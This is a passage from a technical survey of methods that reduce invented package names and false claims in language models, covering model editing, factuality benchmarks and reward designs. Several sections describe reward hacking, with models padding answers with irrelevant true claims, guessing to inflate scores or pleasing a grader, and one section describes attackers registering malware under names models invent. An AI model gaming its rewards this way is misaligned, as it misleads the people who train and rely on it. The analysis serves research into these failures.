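### Editing the boundary between real and invented names

Model editing changes a small part of a network to correct a specific behaviour. Most editing methods replace one fact with another, such as an outdated answer with a current one. That doesn't fit package names well, because one response often mixes real and invented names and no single answer is correct. Liu and colleagues treat the error as a blurred boundary between valid and invalid names, and built a method called BOUND to sharpen that boundary.

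They first asked each model for package recommendations five times per prompt. They kept the prompts for which more than half of the answers contained an invented name, and chose 50 of these for editing. A name counted as valid only if the package had a release on PyPI from before the model's training cutoff.

BOUND next looks for the parts of the network that matter most. For each prompt, it computes a risk score from the scores the model gives to possible tokens at the start of its answer:

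risk = log Σ exp(scores of tokens from invented names) − *λ* log Σ exp(scores of tokens from valid names)

A high risk means that the model tends to produce invented names, and *λ* sets how much the valid names count. To measure how strongly each weight matrix affects the risk, BOUND then multiplies every weight by the rate at which the risk changes with it and averages the absolute values within each matrix. It edits only the five matrices with the highest averages.

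Even there, the original weights stay fixed. BOUND adds a LoRA adapter to each matrix, a correction formed by multiplying two thin matrices together. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of the size used here has 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers to train, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Training the adapters combines three losses:

- The ordinary loss on a list of the valid packages, so that the model keeps recommending them.
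- An "unlikelihood" loss, −log(1 − *p*), on each invented name. It is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.01 when *p* is 0.01.
- A KL penalty for changing the model's predictions on the original prompt and on prompts about the valid packages.

The team tested BOUND on DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average percentage of package names that were invented.

| Task | Before editing | After editing | Relative drop |
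|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending packages, prompts used for editing | 44.6 | 9.0 | 79.9% |
| Recommending packages, other prompts | 44.2 | 15.3 | 65.4% |
| Writing `pip install` commands | 33.4 | 22.0 | 34.0% |
| Writing code | 26.2 | 22.8 | 12.8% |

The second row is better evidence of generalisation than the *LLM Ghostbusters* test because it covers different tasks rather than rewordings. The prompts were still difficult for each model, so the rates do not apply to everyday use.

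In the last row, the edited models invented nearly as many packages as before when they wrote programs. Some of these may be measurement errors, because Liu and colleagues used the *unedited* model to convert import names into install names, and it may have invented some itself. Even so, the weak result casts doubt on how much adaptive unlearning helps with code, since Spracklen and colleagues both trained and tested on package lists. The very small change they found in the model's code could also mean that its imports hardly changed.

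Some of the competing methods reduced invented names mainly by making models stop naming packages. On the prompts used for editing, an older method, ROME, cut the share of Llama's answers containing an invented package from 83% to 16%. But the share containing at least one real package fell from 82% to 1%, and 43% of the few packages Llama still named were invented, the same as before. After full fine-tuning, Llama's install commands contained almost no package names. Judging a retrained model therefore also requires checking how often it still names real packages. BOUND passed this check on average, although the edited Qwen3 named a real package in 74% of its answers to new prompts, down from 80%.

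The three losses depend on one another. Without the loss on valid packages, only 15% of answers contained a real package, compared with 82% for the full method. Without the unlikelihood loss, 56% of names were invented, more than in the unedited models. Training a model to write plausible lists of packages, without marking any names as wrong, apparently led it to write longer or less accurate lists.

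BOUND took an average of 24 seconds to find the matrices and 83 seconds to edit them. Its adapters fill 731 kilobytes, whereas a fully fine-tuned copy of the model fills about 14 gigabytes. After the edits, the share of HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt fell by about 1.4 percentage points for DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen3 and rose by 0.6 points for Llama.

### Training on facts about software

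A registry can be used to check whether a package exists, but not which Python function reports a variable's type. For questions like that, Yang and colleagues built *CodeSimpleQA*, a benchmark of 1,498 short questions about software, 782 in English and 716 in Chinese. They took the answers from documentation and other programming sites, and a language model compares each response with the reference answer. The benchmark's size is slightly uncertain because only 312 questions remain at the end of the paper's account of human checking.

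The score is an F-score, the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of the questions the model attempted. It simplifies to

F = 2 × correct / (all questions + attempted questions)

If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 40 wrong and declines 20, its F-score is 80/180, or 44.4%. If it guesses on those 20 and gets five right, the score rises to 90/200, or 45%, even though its wrong answers increase from 40 to 55. A guess raises the F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score.

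To train a model on such facts, the team searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for pages about code. They filtered the pages for quality, grouped them by topic and had DeepSeek-V3.1 turn them into questions with one clear answer. They told it to avoid facts that change, such as the latest version of Python. A language model then checked each answer against the source page and kept only those it judged correct. This produced 66.9 million question-answer pairs.

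Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on these pairs, then applied GRPO with a reward of 1 for each matching answer.

| Stage | English F-score | Chinese F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.9 | 40.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 42.3 | 45.2 |

The final English score is close to that of Qwen3-Coder-480B (42.6), a model 15 times as large, but far below GPT-5's 62.9. With 782 questions, chance could produce a gap of nearly five points between two unrelated models, so the English gain alone does not establish that reinforcement learning helped. The similar gain in Chinese makes chance a less likely explanation. The training pages also came from the same kinds of site as the benchmark, including official documentation and Stack Overflow, so some of the improvement may come from training on facts that the benchmark also tests.

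These gains do not show that the model makes fewer false statements. The reward treats "I don't know" and a wrong answer alike, so reinforcement learning encourages guessing on every question, which can raise the F-score. A fair test would compare the number of wrong answers the model gave before and after training.

The benchmark also shows that code-specialised models have at most a small advantage over general ones, even in knowledge of software. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the coding version had the higher English score at all six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, by 1.6 to 2.8 points. At 32 billion, the coding version scored 33.9 and the general version 32.3. In Chinese, the general version was ahead at the two smallest sizes. In the newer Qwen3 pair, the general model had the higher English score, with 34.7 after its July 2025 update compared with 31.3 for Qwen3-Coder-30B. The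 general model's original version scored 32.7, so more than half of that gap came from the update.

Yang and colleagues then compared their trained model with a retrieval system that looked up documentation before answering. They used 100 questions about material from before 2024 and 100 about later material.

| Method | Older material | Newer material |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 71 | 68 |
| Model after all training | 42 | 24 |

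Retrieval won by 29 points on the older material and by 44 on the newer. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning handles stable concepts better, since retrieval was far ahead on those too. The trained model had some advantages, including faster answers. The test probably favours retrieval, because people wrote the questions from the kind of documentation a search can find. But after 66.9 million training examples and two rounds of training, the model was still well behind one that could look things up. For individual facts about software, retrieval therefore looks like the better choice wherever a good source is available.

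### Teaching a model to apply documented changes

A model may look up a change to a function and still not use it. In *ReCode*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B a description of a change to Python's `math.degrees` function, which normally converts radians to degrees. According to the description, the function could now convert gradians too. The model ignored the new option and wrote its own conversion, multiplying gradians by 90/200, which turns a right angle (100 gradians) into 45 degrees instead of 90.

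ReCode trains the model to follow whatever library change the prompt describes, rather than to memorise each change. Each training example contains a library's name and version, a description of the change and a program written for the old version, and the model has to rewrite the program for the new version. The changes came from the release notes of nine Python libraries, mostly for data science. GPT-4 wrote the old and new programs, and five students with a software background checked them, leaving 1,786 examples.

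The reward has two parts. The model gets +1 for setting out its reasoning and code in the requested format and −1 otherwise. The second part depends on the code:

- If the code breaks Python's syntax rules, the reward is −2.
- Otherwise, the reward is 3.5 × similarity − 1.5, where similarity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how few edits would turn the model's code into the reference program.

One training example concerns NumPy's `cross` function, which no longer recommends two-dimensional vectors. The new program adds a zero to each vector:

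```python
import numpy as np
a = np.array([1, 2, 0])
b = np.array([3, 4, 0])
result = np.cross(a, b)
```

The old program is the same without the two zeros, a difference of six characters in about 90. If similarity is the share of characters that need no edit, a model that copied the old program would score about 0.93, for a reward of 1.77 out of 2. GRPO can still learn from this small gap because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If half the answers earn 2 and half earn 1.77, their advantages are +1 and −1. But this division also magnifies differences that don't matter, such as the choice of variable names.

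Text similarity also cannot reveal a mistake in the reference program. The old and new programs should do the same thing, but the old one returns −2 and the new one returns the vector [0, 0, −2]. Running both would have exposed the difference. Wu and colleagues chose text similarity over tests because they wanted to train the model to carry out the change, whether or not the rest of the program was correct.

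A reward for exact matches raised Qwen's score on the main benchmark by only 1.1 points under GRPO, compared with 7.4 for the similarity reward. One likely reason is that exact matching produced more groups in which every answer received the same reward, and such groups give GRPO no training signal. Rewarding the format alone lowered the score by 2.3 points.

The main test was CodeUpdateArena, a set of 670 tasks about invented changes to real functions, including the one to `math.degrees`. Each prompt describes the change, and tests check the resulting code. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt on CodeUpdateArena and on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval that measures general coding. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that skips groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong.

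| Model and training | CodeUpdateArena | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, untrained | 67.3 | 84.1 |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 69.4 | 70.2 |
| with ReCode (GRPO) | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| with ReCode (DAPO) | 78.7 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B, untrained | 59.1 | 71.3 |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 53.4 | 64.0 |
| with ReCode (GRPO) | 63.6 | 67.7 |
| with ReCode (DAPO) | 63.6 | 68.9 |

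With DAPO, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model slightly outperformed two 32-billion-parameter models, which scored 75.7 and 78.2. ReCode lowered each model's general coding score by about two to four points, much less than supervised fine-tuning on the same examples did. The training task differed from the test task, so the models had learned something more general than how to rewrite old programs. On 20 further questions that each involved several changes at once, Qwen's score rose from 35% to 60%.

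Wu and colleagues measured these gains on CodeUpdateArena after correcting unclear prompts and faulty tests in the benchmark. DeepSeek-Coder scored 59.1 on the corrected version, compared with 46.8 in the benchmark's original paper. That difference is more than twice the improvement from ReCode.

ReCode makes a model follow its documentation more closely, but this does not necessarily make the model more accurate. In one example, the prompt required the model to call `math.degrees` with an invented option for gradians. The trained model did so, although the real function has no such option and the program would stop with a `TypeError` in ordinary Python. The test rightly counts this as a success because the model did what the prompt required, but a model trained this way would presumably follow a wrong or malicious manual just as readily.

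Other evidence confirms that documentation in the prompt is often not enough. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on two recent libraries they were unlikely to know, and gave them the exact description of every function each task required. For one of the libraries, numba-cuda, the descriptions raised Llama 3.1 8B's first-attempt success rate only from 8.1% to 13.1%, and that of the far larger DeepSeek-V3 from 30.0% to 39.0%. In one failure, the description listed three arguments for a function and the model supplied only one.

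Their remedy, PriCoder, has a model write its own exercises from a library's documentation, first on single functions and then on combinations. Software discards exercises that have syntax errors or fail automatically written tests, and another automatic check assesses whether the code does what the exercise asks. This filtering is necessary because when the team had DeepSeek-V3 write 200 exercises directly, 46% contained obvious runtime errors, often from nonexistent functions. Training on the filtered exercises raised success rates by 14 to 32 points over models given neither training nor documentation. Unlike ReCode, PriCoder teaches the model one particular library, so a company would need to repeat the work for each library and again after major changes.

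### Poisoned registries

Both adaptive unlearning and BOUND treat registered names as acceptable, which an attacker can exploit. Suppose an attacker publishes malware under a name that a model often invents. The next copy of PyPI's index will include the name, so adaptive unlearning will mark it as real and train the model to recommend it more often. Raj and Sahu warn that an ordinary existence check would also let the malware through, but such a check would not make the model more likely to suggest it. Spracklen and colleagues acknowledge the danger in adaptive unlearning and note that nothing in their loop would detect it.

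They advise training only on a copy of the registry that somebody has audited for such packages. BOUND's rule offers partial protection because it treats any package first released after the model's training cutoff as invented, including one that an attacker registers in response to the finished model. But the rule also marks legitimate new packages as invented, and it would miss a package that an attacker registered before the cutoff after studying an older model.

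After Churilov collected the models' answers, someone uploaded malware to the registry under one of the invented names. A copy of the registry made while that package was online would have listed the name as real. The names that models invent most often are both the most likely to appear in the training loop and the most attractive to an attacker.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

A retrained model reflects the registry as it was when it was copied for training. If a developer later publishes a useful package under a name that training suppressed, the model will tend not to suggest it. Correcting this takes another round of training, whereas a filter outside the model needs only a new list.

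Function calls also go out of date. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites one study in which 37.4% of the API calls that GPT-3.5 suggested were deprecated, and other research showing that programmers eventually replaced only 22% of deprecated calls. Public code therefore still contains many old calls long after a library has changed, and training on newer public code would not by itself teach a model to use the new ones.

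Retrieval adapts more easily than retraining. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored programs once with deprecated calls accepted and once with only current calls accepted. Retrieval had the smallest gap between the two scores, 3.66 points, which suggests that the retrieved documentation steered the models away from deprecated functions. But a mixture-of-experts method, which also changes the model, scored highest when only current calls were accepted.

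ReCode should go out of date more slowly than the other training methods because it trains the model only to use facts supplied in the prompt. BOUND's edits go out of date, but they are easy to renew because each takes under two minutes. It is less clear how many edits a model can undergo without damage. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which repeated editing harmed models' general abilities and made them forget things, and they tested BOUND only with single rounds of editing.

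### When one invented name replaces another

Lowering a name's probability raises the probability of everything else the model might write. Suppose a model has three candidate names for a task: two invented ones with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a real one with 0.2. If training removes the first name and the others keep their proportions, the second invented name rises to 0.6 and the real one to 0.4. The total probability of an invented name falls only from 0.8 to 0.6, and the most probable name is still an invented one.

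Adaptive unlearning handles this by sampling again after each round to find the second name and suppress it too. Reinforcing the real name at the same time shifts probability towards it. Rewording the prompts also seems to help. In a separate series of runs on the smaller model, 10.7% of names were invented with no rewording and 3.9% with six rewordings of each prompt. With ten, the rate rose to 6.3%, so more rewording is not always better.

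Suppressing invented names can also make real names that share their tokens less likely. If a model has made up an extension for Flask, lowering the probability of every token in its name may also lower the probability of Flask-Login and Flask-Mail. Spracklen and colleagues recognised this risk but did not measure it.

When no suitable package exists, any name the model gives is wrong. Spracklen and colleagues describe another team's work that trains models to give a reply such as "I'm not sure" instead of inventing a name, but their own method does not teach that reply. BOUND's evaluation would count it as a failure on one of its three measures, the share of answers that name at least one real package.

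## Rewarding answers whose claims match retrieved sources

In reinforcement learning, developers can reward a model according to how well its answer agrees with documents retrieved about the topic. This method suits a page of explanation that mixes true statements with false ones. Such a page can't be checked by looking up a package name in a registry, or by the method Yang and colleagues used in *CodeSimpleQA*, which compares a short answer with a known one.

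OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) searched the web, cited pages in its answers and learned from people's comparisons of those answers. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) had to back up its answers with exact quotations, and people judged whether each quotation supported the answer. Newer methods use language models as judges, so developers can score many thousands of answers during training.

### From an answer to a number

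The usual process has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, each a single fact that makes sense on its own.
2. Software searches for passages about each claim.
3. Another model, the verifier, reads the claim and the passages and labels the claim supported, contradicted or inconclusive.
4. A formula turns the labels into a reward.

Suppose a model writes that Pillow began as a fork of PIL, that its `resize` function takes the height first, and that the first version took two weeks to write. Pillow's documentation supports the first claim and contradicts the second, and a search would probably find nothing about the third. The answer's factual precision is 1/3 if only supported claims count, but two of the three claims pass if only contradictions count as errors.

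Checking every claim is slow. VeriScore, a tool for evaluating long answers, checks claims using Google Search and takes about two minutes per answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut this to under five seconds by checking claims in parallel, but the checking models ran on 32 high-end GPUs.

### Two reward formulas

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues built their reward on VeriScore's counts:

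reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μ* × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

*T* is the number of claims and *F* the number that the verifier finds supported. The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. For the third, a language model compares the answer with one from the original model. This comparison is meant to catch answers that are true but irrelevant. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

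Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, proposed a simpler rule called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward:

reward = 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, otherwise 0

Before training, the researchers stored up to ten web pages for each prompt. During training, software picked the eight passages most relevant to each answer, and Qwen3-32B checked the whole answer against them in one pass, without splitting it into claims. This method processed answers two to four times as fast as their version of VeriScore.

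To compare the two formulas, suppose a model gives four answers to one question. The first makes ten claims, of which the documents support nine and contradict one. The second keeps the error and adds ten true but irrelevant claims. The third makes only five claims, all supported, and the fourth is "I don't know". Suppose also that the judge prefers the first and third answers to the reference answer, but not the other two. With *μ* = 0.1, the rewards are:

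| Answer | Supported claims | VeriScore reward, *λ* = 0 | VeriScore reward, *λ* = 0.1 | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One error | 9 of 10 | 0.92 | 1.15 | 0 |
| One error, padded | 19 of 20 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Short and correct | 5 of 5 | 0.93 | 1.11 | 1 |
| Abstention | None | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the precision term alone, the padded answer would score 19/21, or 0.90, and the unpadded one 9/11, or 0.82, even though both contain the same error. The relevance term narrowly reverses that order, but a large weight on detail gives the padded answer the higher score again.

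The VeriScore reward also discourages abstention. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. With *λ* = 0, the three answers that make claims have advantages of +0.22 to +0.24, while the abstention has −0.69. An update on this group would mostly make "I don't know" less likely.

Padding an answer doesn't raise its binary reward, because any error still brings the score to zero. Leaving out doubtful claims does raise the expected reward. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of passing, an answer with ten claims would be free of contradictions 60% of the time, and an answer with thirty claims only 21% of the time. A guess with probability *c* of being right scores *c* on average, while an abstention always scores 1, so guessing does as well as abstaining only if the guess is certain to be right.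 Only the KL penalty stops the model from learning to abstain every time, by keeping it close to its original habit of answering.

### What the VeriScore reward did

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,000 questions written by Llama 4. They used 3,000 for supervised fine-tuning and the rest for reinforcement learning. The target for fine-tuning was the most accurate of ten sampled answers. One alternative was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers collected in advance. The table gives averages over six sets of questions that need long factual answers. GPT-4o judged which answers were better.

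| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning and GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

GRPO reduced unsupported claims from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer. DPO reached almost the same precision, so the main advantage of reinforcement learning here was keeping the answers useful. The team did not test coding or mathematics.

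The best model used *λ* = 0 and *μ* = 0.1, so its reward had no term for detail. When the team rewarded precision alone, 69.7% of claims were supported, but GPT-4o preferred only 43.5% of the answers. Adding a small reward for detail without the relevance term raised precision to 74.5% but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%, because the model had learned to pad its answers. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes wrote that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law.

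Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also warn that rewarding precision leads to shorter answers, but the model they trained on precision alone made more supported claims than the original, 30.0 per answer compared with 23.5. The 1 added to the number of claims in the denominator may explain this. One supported claim out of one scores 0.5, whereas 50 out of 50 score 0.98, so the precision term also rewards length.

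### What the binary reward did

Chen, Asai and colleagues compared several kinds of training on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each kind of training used prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval measures the general quality of chat answers, and HumanEval+ measures coding.

| Training | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | HumanEval+ |
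|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 83.8 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 86.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 83.4 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 86.1 |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, the binary reward did only three points better than the VeriScore reward in long answers. The gap was wider with the smaller model, where the binary reward cut unsupported claims from 66.2% to 37.7% and the VeriScore reward cut them to 46.9%. The 8-billion-parameter model showed the biggest difference in short answers, as expected from a reward that treats abstention as a success.

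The drop in AlpacaEval under the VeriScore reward should be interpreted with caution, because Chen, Asai and colleagues apparently rewarded precision without the relevance term that kept answers useful in the experiments by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training whenever a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general skills, so the good scores in the last row partly reflect when training stopped. Still, the average over ten such tests was 61.6 before training with the binary reward and 62.2 after, so a large hidden loss in the skills tested is unlikely.

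After training, the model made fewer claims and abstained more often. In biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). On PopQA, a set of short questions about well-known and obscure subjects, the trained model abstained on 55.2% of questions. The published percentages imply that, per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 71 to 27 and correct ones from about 20 to 18. When the team told the trained model to guess anyway, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so the abstentions were not due to lost knowledge.

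These results depend on the KL penalty. In a separate test with *β* = 0.001, the model was rewarded for answers too short to be useful, and raising *β* to 0.003 prevented this. Yet the main results for the 8-billion-parameter model used 0.001, so developers probably have to find the right value for each model.

The team also tried intermediate designs. One gave a reward of 1 whenever VeriScore's precision exceeded 0.5, another used the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, and a third had the verifier rate accuracy from 0 to 10. All three lowered answer quality. Under the second, the model wrote true but less relevant statements. The benefit seems to come from failing the entire answer for any contradiction, since the first design also used a binary score and still lowered quality.

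### A comparison by another team

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models with both rewards and got much weaker results. The table shows average precision and coverage on five sets of questions. Coverage is the number of supported claims divided by the typical number for that kind of question, capped at 100%.

| Training | Qwen3-8B: precision | Qwen3-8B: coverage | Llama-3.1-8B: precision | Llama-3.1-8B: coverage |
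|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60.2% | 79.4% | 62.9% | 67.7% |
| VeriScore reward | 60.3% | 78.0% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
| Binary reward | 62.7% | 76.2% | 62.6% | 81.0% |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 70.8% | 73.1% | 70.4% | 79.0% |

Both rewards made Llama state more true facts, but neither improved the share of its claims that were true. Neither reward made much difference to Qwen3-8B. On biographies, the binary reward increased this model's unsupported claims from 69.3% to 70.4%, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported a fall from 76.2% to 45.8%.

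The studies used different training runs and verifiers, and researchers often tune rival methods less carefully than their own. Before the comparison, Luo and colleagues had also trained Llama to write out its reasoning, which may have produced some of the improvement that the VeriScore reward would otherwise bring. But the gap on biographies is too large to dismiss. The size of the benefit from either reward is uncertain until other researchers repeat the experiments.

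The method in the last row uses supervised training instead of a reward. Software splits the model's reasoning into steps, checks the claims in each step with VeriScore and labels the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to remove or soften anything that rests on unreliable steps. The model trains on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer, so that it learns to label its own steps and leave out claims that rest on unreliable ones. The best cut-off for "reliable" depends on how harmful a false claim is relative to the value of a true one, as does the break-even penalty for a guess.

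This improved precision by 10.6 points for Qwen3-8B but reduced coverage by 6.3. A further stage, in which the smaller Qwen models learned from a larger one, recovered 3.7 points of Qwen3-8B's coverage but lowered its precision by 1.1 points. After training, the Qwen models' answers were 56% to 63% shorter. Luo and colleagues used VeriScore both to label the training data and to measure the results, so the models might partly have learned to write what VeriScore accepts. The same concern applies to the VeriScore reward, but not to the binary reward, which depends only on whether a verifier finds a contradiction.

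An earlier method, in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), adds the average factuality of the reasoning steps to the reward for a correct final answer. Two answers that reach the same wrong conclusion can then get different rewards, so GRPO can still train the model when every final answer in a group is wrong.

### Making padding less profitable

Padding also appeared in medical training. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), by the developers of the medical model of that name, describes training that rewards a model for following clinical guidelines and penalises it for the share of its claims that are false. A model can lower that share by adding true statements of little value, or avoid the penalty by saying less.

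The team's remedy for padding starts by grouping claims with similar meanings and counting each group once. It then gives each remaining claim a weight *w*, its highest similarity to any sentence in the answer:

penalty = − (sum of *w* over claims that are refuted or uncertain) / (sum of *w* over all claims)

If an answer has one error in ten claims and all weights are equal, the penalty is −0.10. Padding the answer with ten paraphrases of its true claims leaves the penalty at −0.10, because grouping removes them. Adding ten different true claims shrinks the penalty to −0.05, even if they are irrelevant. The weights may do little to prevent this, because an irrelevant claim is still very similar to the sentence it came from. The formula therefore stops the model from reducing the penalty through repetition, but not necessarily through irrelevant claims, such as a digression about immigration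 law.

To prevent excessive caution, the team multiplies the penalty by a gate, which depends on the task score *R* (from 0 to 1):

total reward = *R* + *σ*(10 × (*R* − 0.85)/0.2) × penalty

The gate, which *σ* keeps between 0 and 1, is below 0.01 when *R* is 0.75 and above 0.99 when *R* is 0.95, so the model first learns to do the task and then to avoid errors. However, if the model keeps making errors, the formula can reward it more for doing the task slightly worse. When half the weighted claims in an answer are false, a task score of 0.80 gives a total of 0.76, while a task score of 0.90 gives only 0.44.

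### Rewarding what the model already knows

A list of relevant facts would guard against padding more directly, because an irrelevant claim can't match anything on it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, build such lists from the model's own knowledge. Their method, KLCF, has the original model answer each question eight times and checks the claims against a copy of Wikipedia. It keeps the important claims that Wikipedia supports. It also trains a small model on the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a new claim is true.

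During reinforcement learning, KLCF needs no searches. It compares each answer with the checklist and calculates

recall = consistent facts / all facts on the list

precision = consistent facts / (consistent facts + contradicted facts)

If the list has eight facts and an answer states five correctly, contradicts one and omits two, recall is 5/8 (0.63) and precision is 5/6 (0.83). The third part of the reward, truthfulness, is the small model's average score for all the claims in the answer, including those not on the list. The reward also includes smaller terms for overall quality, format and length.

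Li and colleagues varied the weights while training the base version of Qwen2.5-14B. These are their results on LongWiki, a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia.

| Weights for recall, precision and truthfulness | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.1% | 43.5% |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 67.8% | 42.4% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 68.1% | 55.2% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 36.9% | 72.4% |

When rewarded only for truthfulness, the model became accurate by leaving out nearly half of what it had previously covered. Rewarding only the checklist preserved detail but did not improve accuracy. The balanced reward improved both, and on another benchmark, LongFact, a judge preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 94.6% of the time. That rate is less impressive than it looks because the original was a pretrained model that had never learned to follow instructions.

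Calculating this reward took 2.0 seconds per answer, compared with 10.9 for a parallel version of VeriScore. Preparing the checklists and reward models took 20 hours, but developers can reuse them. The tradeoff for this speed is that KLCF trains a model to state facts it has already learned and cannot add new ones. For software, it would also need a source other than Wikipedia, which rarely lists a function's arguments, and someone would have to revise the checklists whenever a library changed.

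### A separate reward for abstaining

The binary reward scores an abstention the same as a correct answer, while the reward in *CodeSimpleQA* scores it the same as an error. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separates the three outcomes, giving +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. A language model compares each answer with a known one, so the reward does not depend on whether retrieved pages support the answer, although in some tests the answering model had such pages in its prompt.

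With a one-point penalty for errors, guessing earns more on average than abstaining when the guess has a more than 50% chance of being right. If the reward for abstaining is *a* instead of 0, the threshold becomes (1 + *a*)/2. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with three values of *a* and tested it on CRAG, a set of factual questions with accompanying web pages. The percentages of correct answers are calculated from the wrong answers and abstentions they report.

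| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Before training, the model answered 48.8% of questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly. With a reward of −1 for both errors and abstentions, it answered 60.3% correctly and 39.5% wrongly, and almost never abstained. Compared with that reward, the three-valued reward led to about four fewer correct answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Without web pages in the prompt, the three-valued reward cut wrong answers from 44.5% to 16.3%, while correct answers fell only from 40.1% to 38.7%.

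Under GRPO, the incentive to abstain varies by question. When wrong answers outnumber right ones in a group, the mean reward is below zero, so an abstention has a positive advantage. When right answers are in the majority, an abstention has a negative advantage and becomes less likely.

Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but this depends on their scoring method. They subtract the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, so an abstention counts as 0, just as it does in the training reward. If each abstention earned half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would score 51.6 and the one trained with 0 would score 49.2. A developer should choose the reward for abstaining based on how much harm a wrong answer would do. An assistant that writes install commands arguably needs a higher threshold for answering than one that suggests variable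 names.

### When the verifier is wrong

The reward depends on how accurately the verifier judges answers. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a simple rule-based check, wrong answers fell to 3.6%. But the truthfulness score was −3.6, which means that correct answers fell to about zero and the model abstained on the other 96%. The rules probably rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly, so almost every attempt to answer counted as an error.

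A small verifier error rate can matter when answers are long. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, independently of one another. An answer with 50 true claims then has about one rejected, and the precision term in the VeriScore reward drops from 0.98 to 0.96. A rule that fails the whole answer for any rejected claim would give it a reward of 1 only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰), compared with 90% for an answer with five true claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues avoid some of this risk by not checking claims one by one, but a verifier that reads a long answer in one pass may overlook errors.

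The Baichuan-M3 team eliminated about 85% of searches by reusing earlier verdicts for claims with similar meanings. This saves time but can add mistakes. The system can treat two claims that differ only in a drug's dosage as equivalent, and may then give one the other's verdict. Claims about software would be just as vulnerable, because a single digit in a version number can determine whether a function exists.

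Missing sources affect the two main designs in opposite ways. The VeriScore reward counts a claim as a failure if the search finds no support, so a model loses reward for true but obscure facts. The binary reward lets such a claim pass because nothing contradicts it. Chen, Asai and colleagues gathered their web pages by searching for the response that an OpenAI model had given in WildChat. If the model in training makes a different claim, the stored pages may not cover it. The researchers also dropped prompts with fewer than three pages, which removed many of the obscure topics on which models probably invent the most.

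If a source is wrong or out of date, both designs reward faithfulness to it over truth.

Measuring how often these errors happen is expensive. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cite an estimate of $4 to check one long answer by hand, and they did no human evaluation of their own.

### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to exploit gaps in how its answers are graded. In one test by Chen, Asai and colleagues, the reward was a language model's rating of each answer's overall quality. With this reward, the share of unsupported claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. The ratings depended more on thoroughness than on accuracy, and correcting a factual error in one answer raised its rating by only 0.1.

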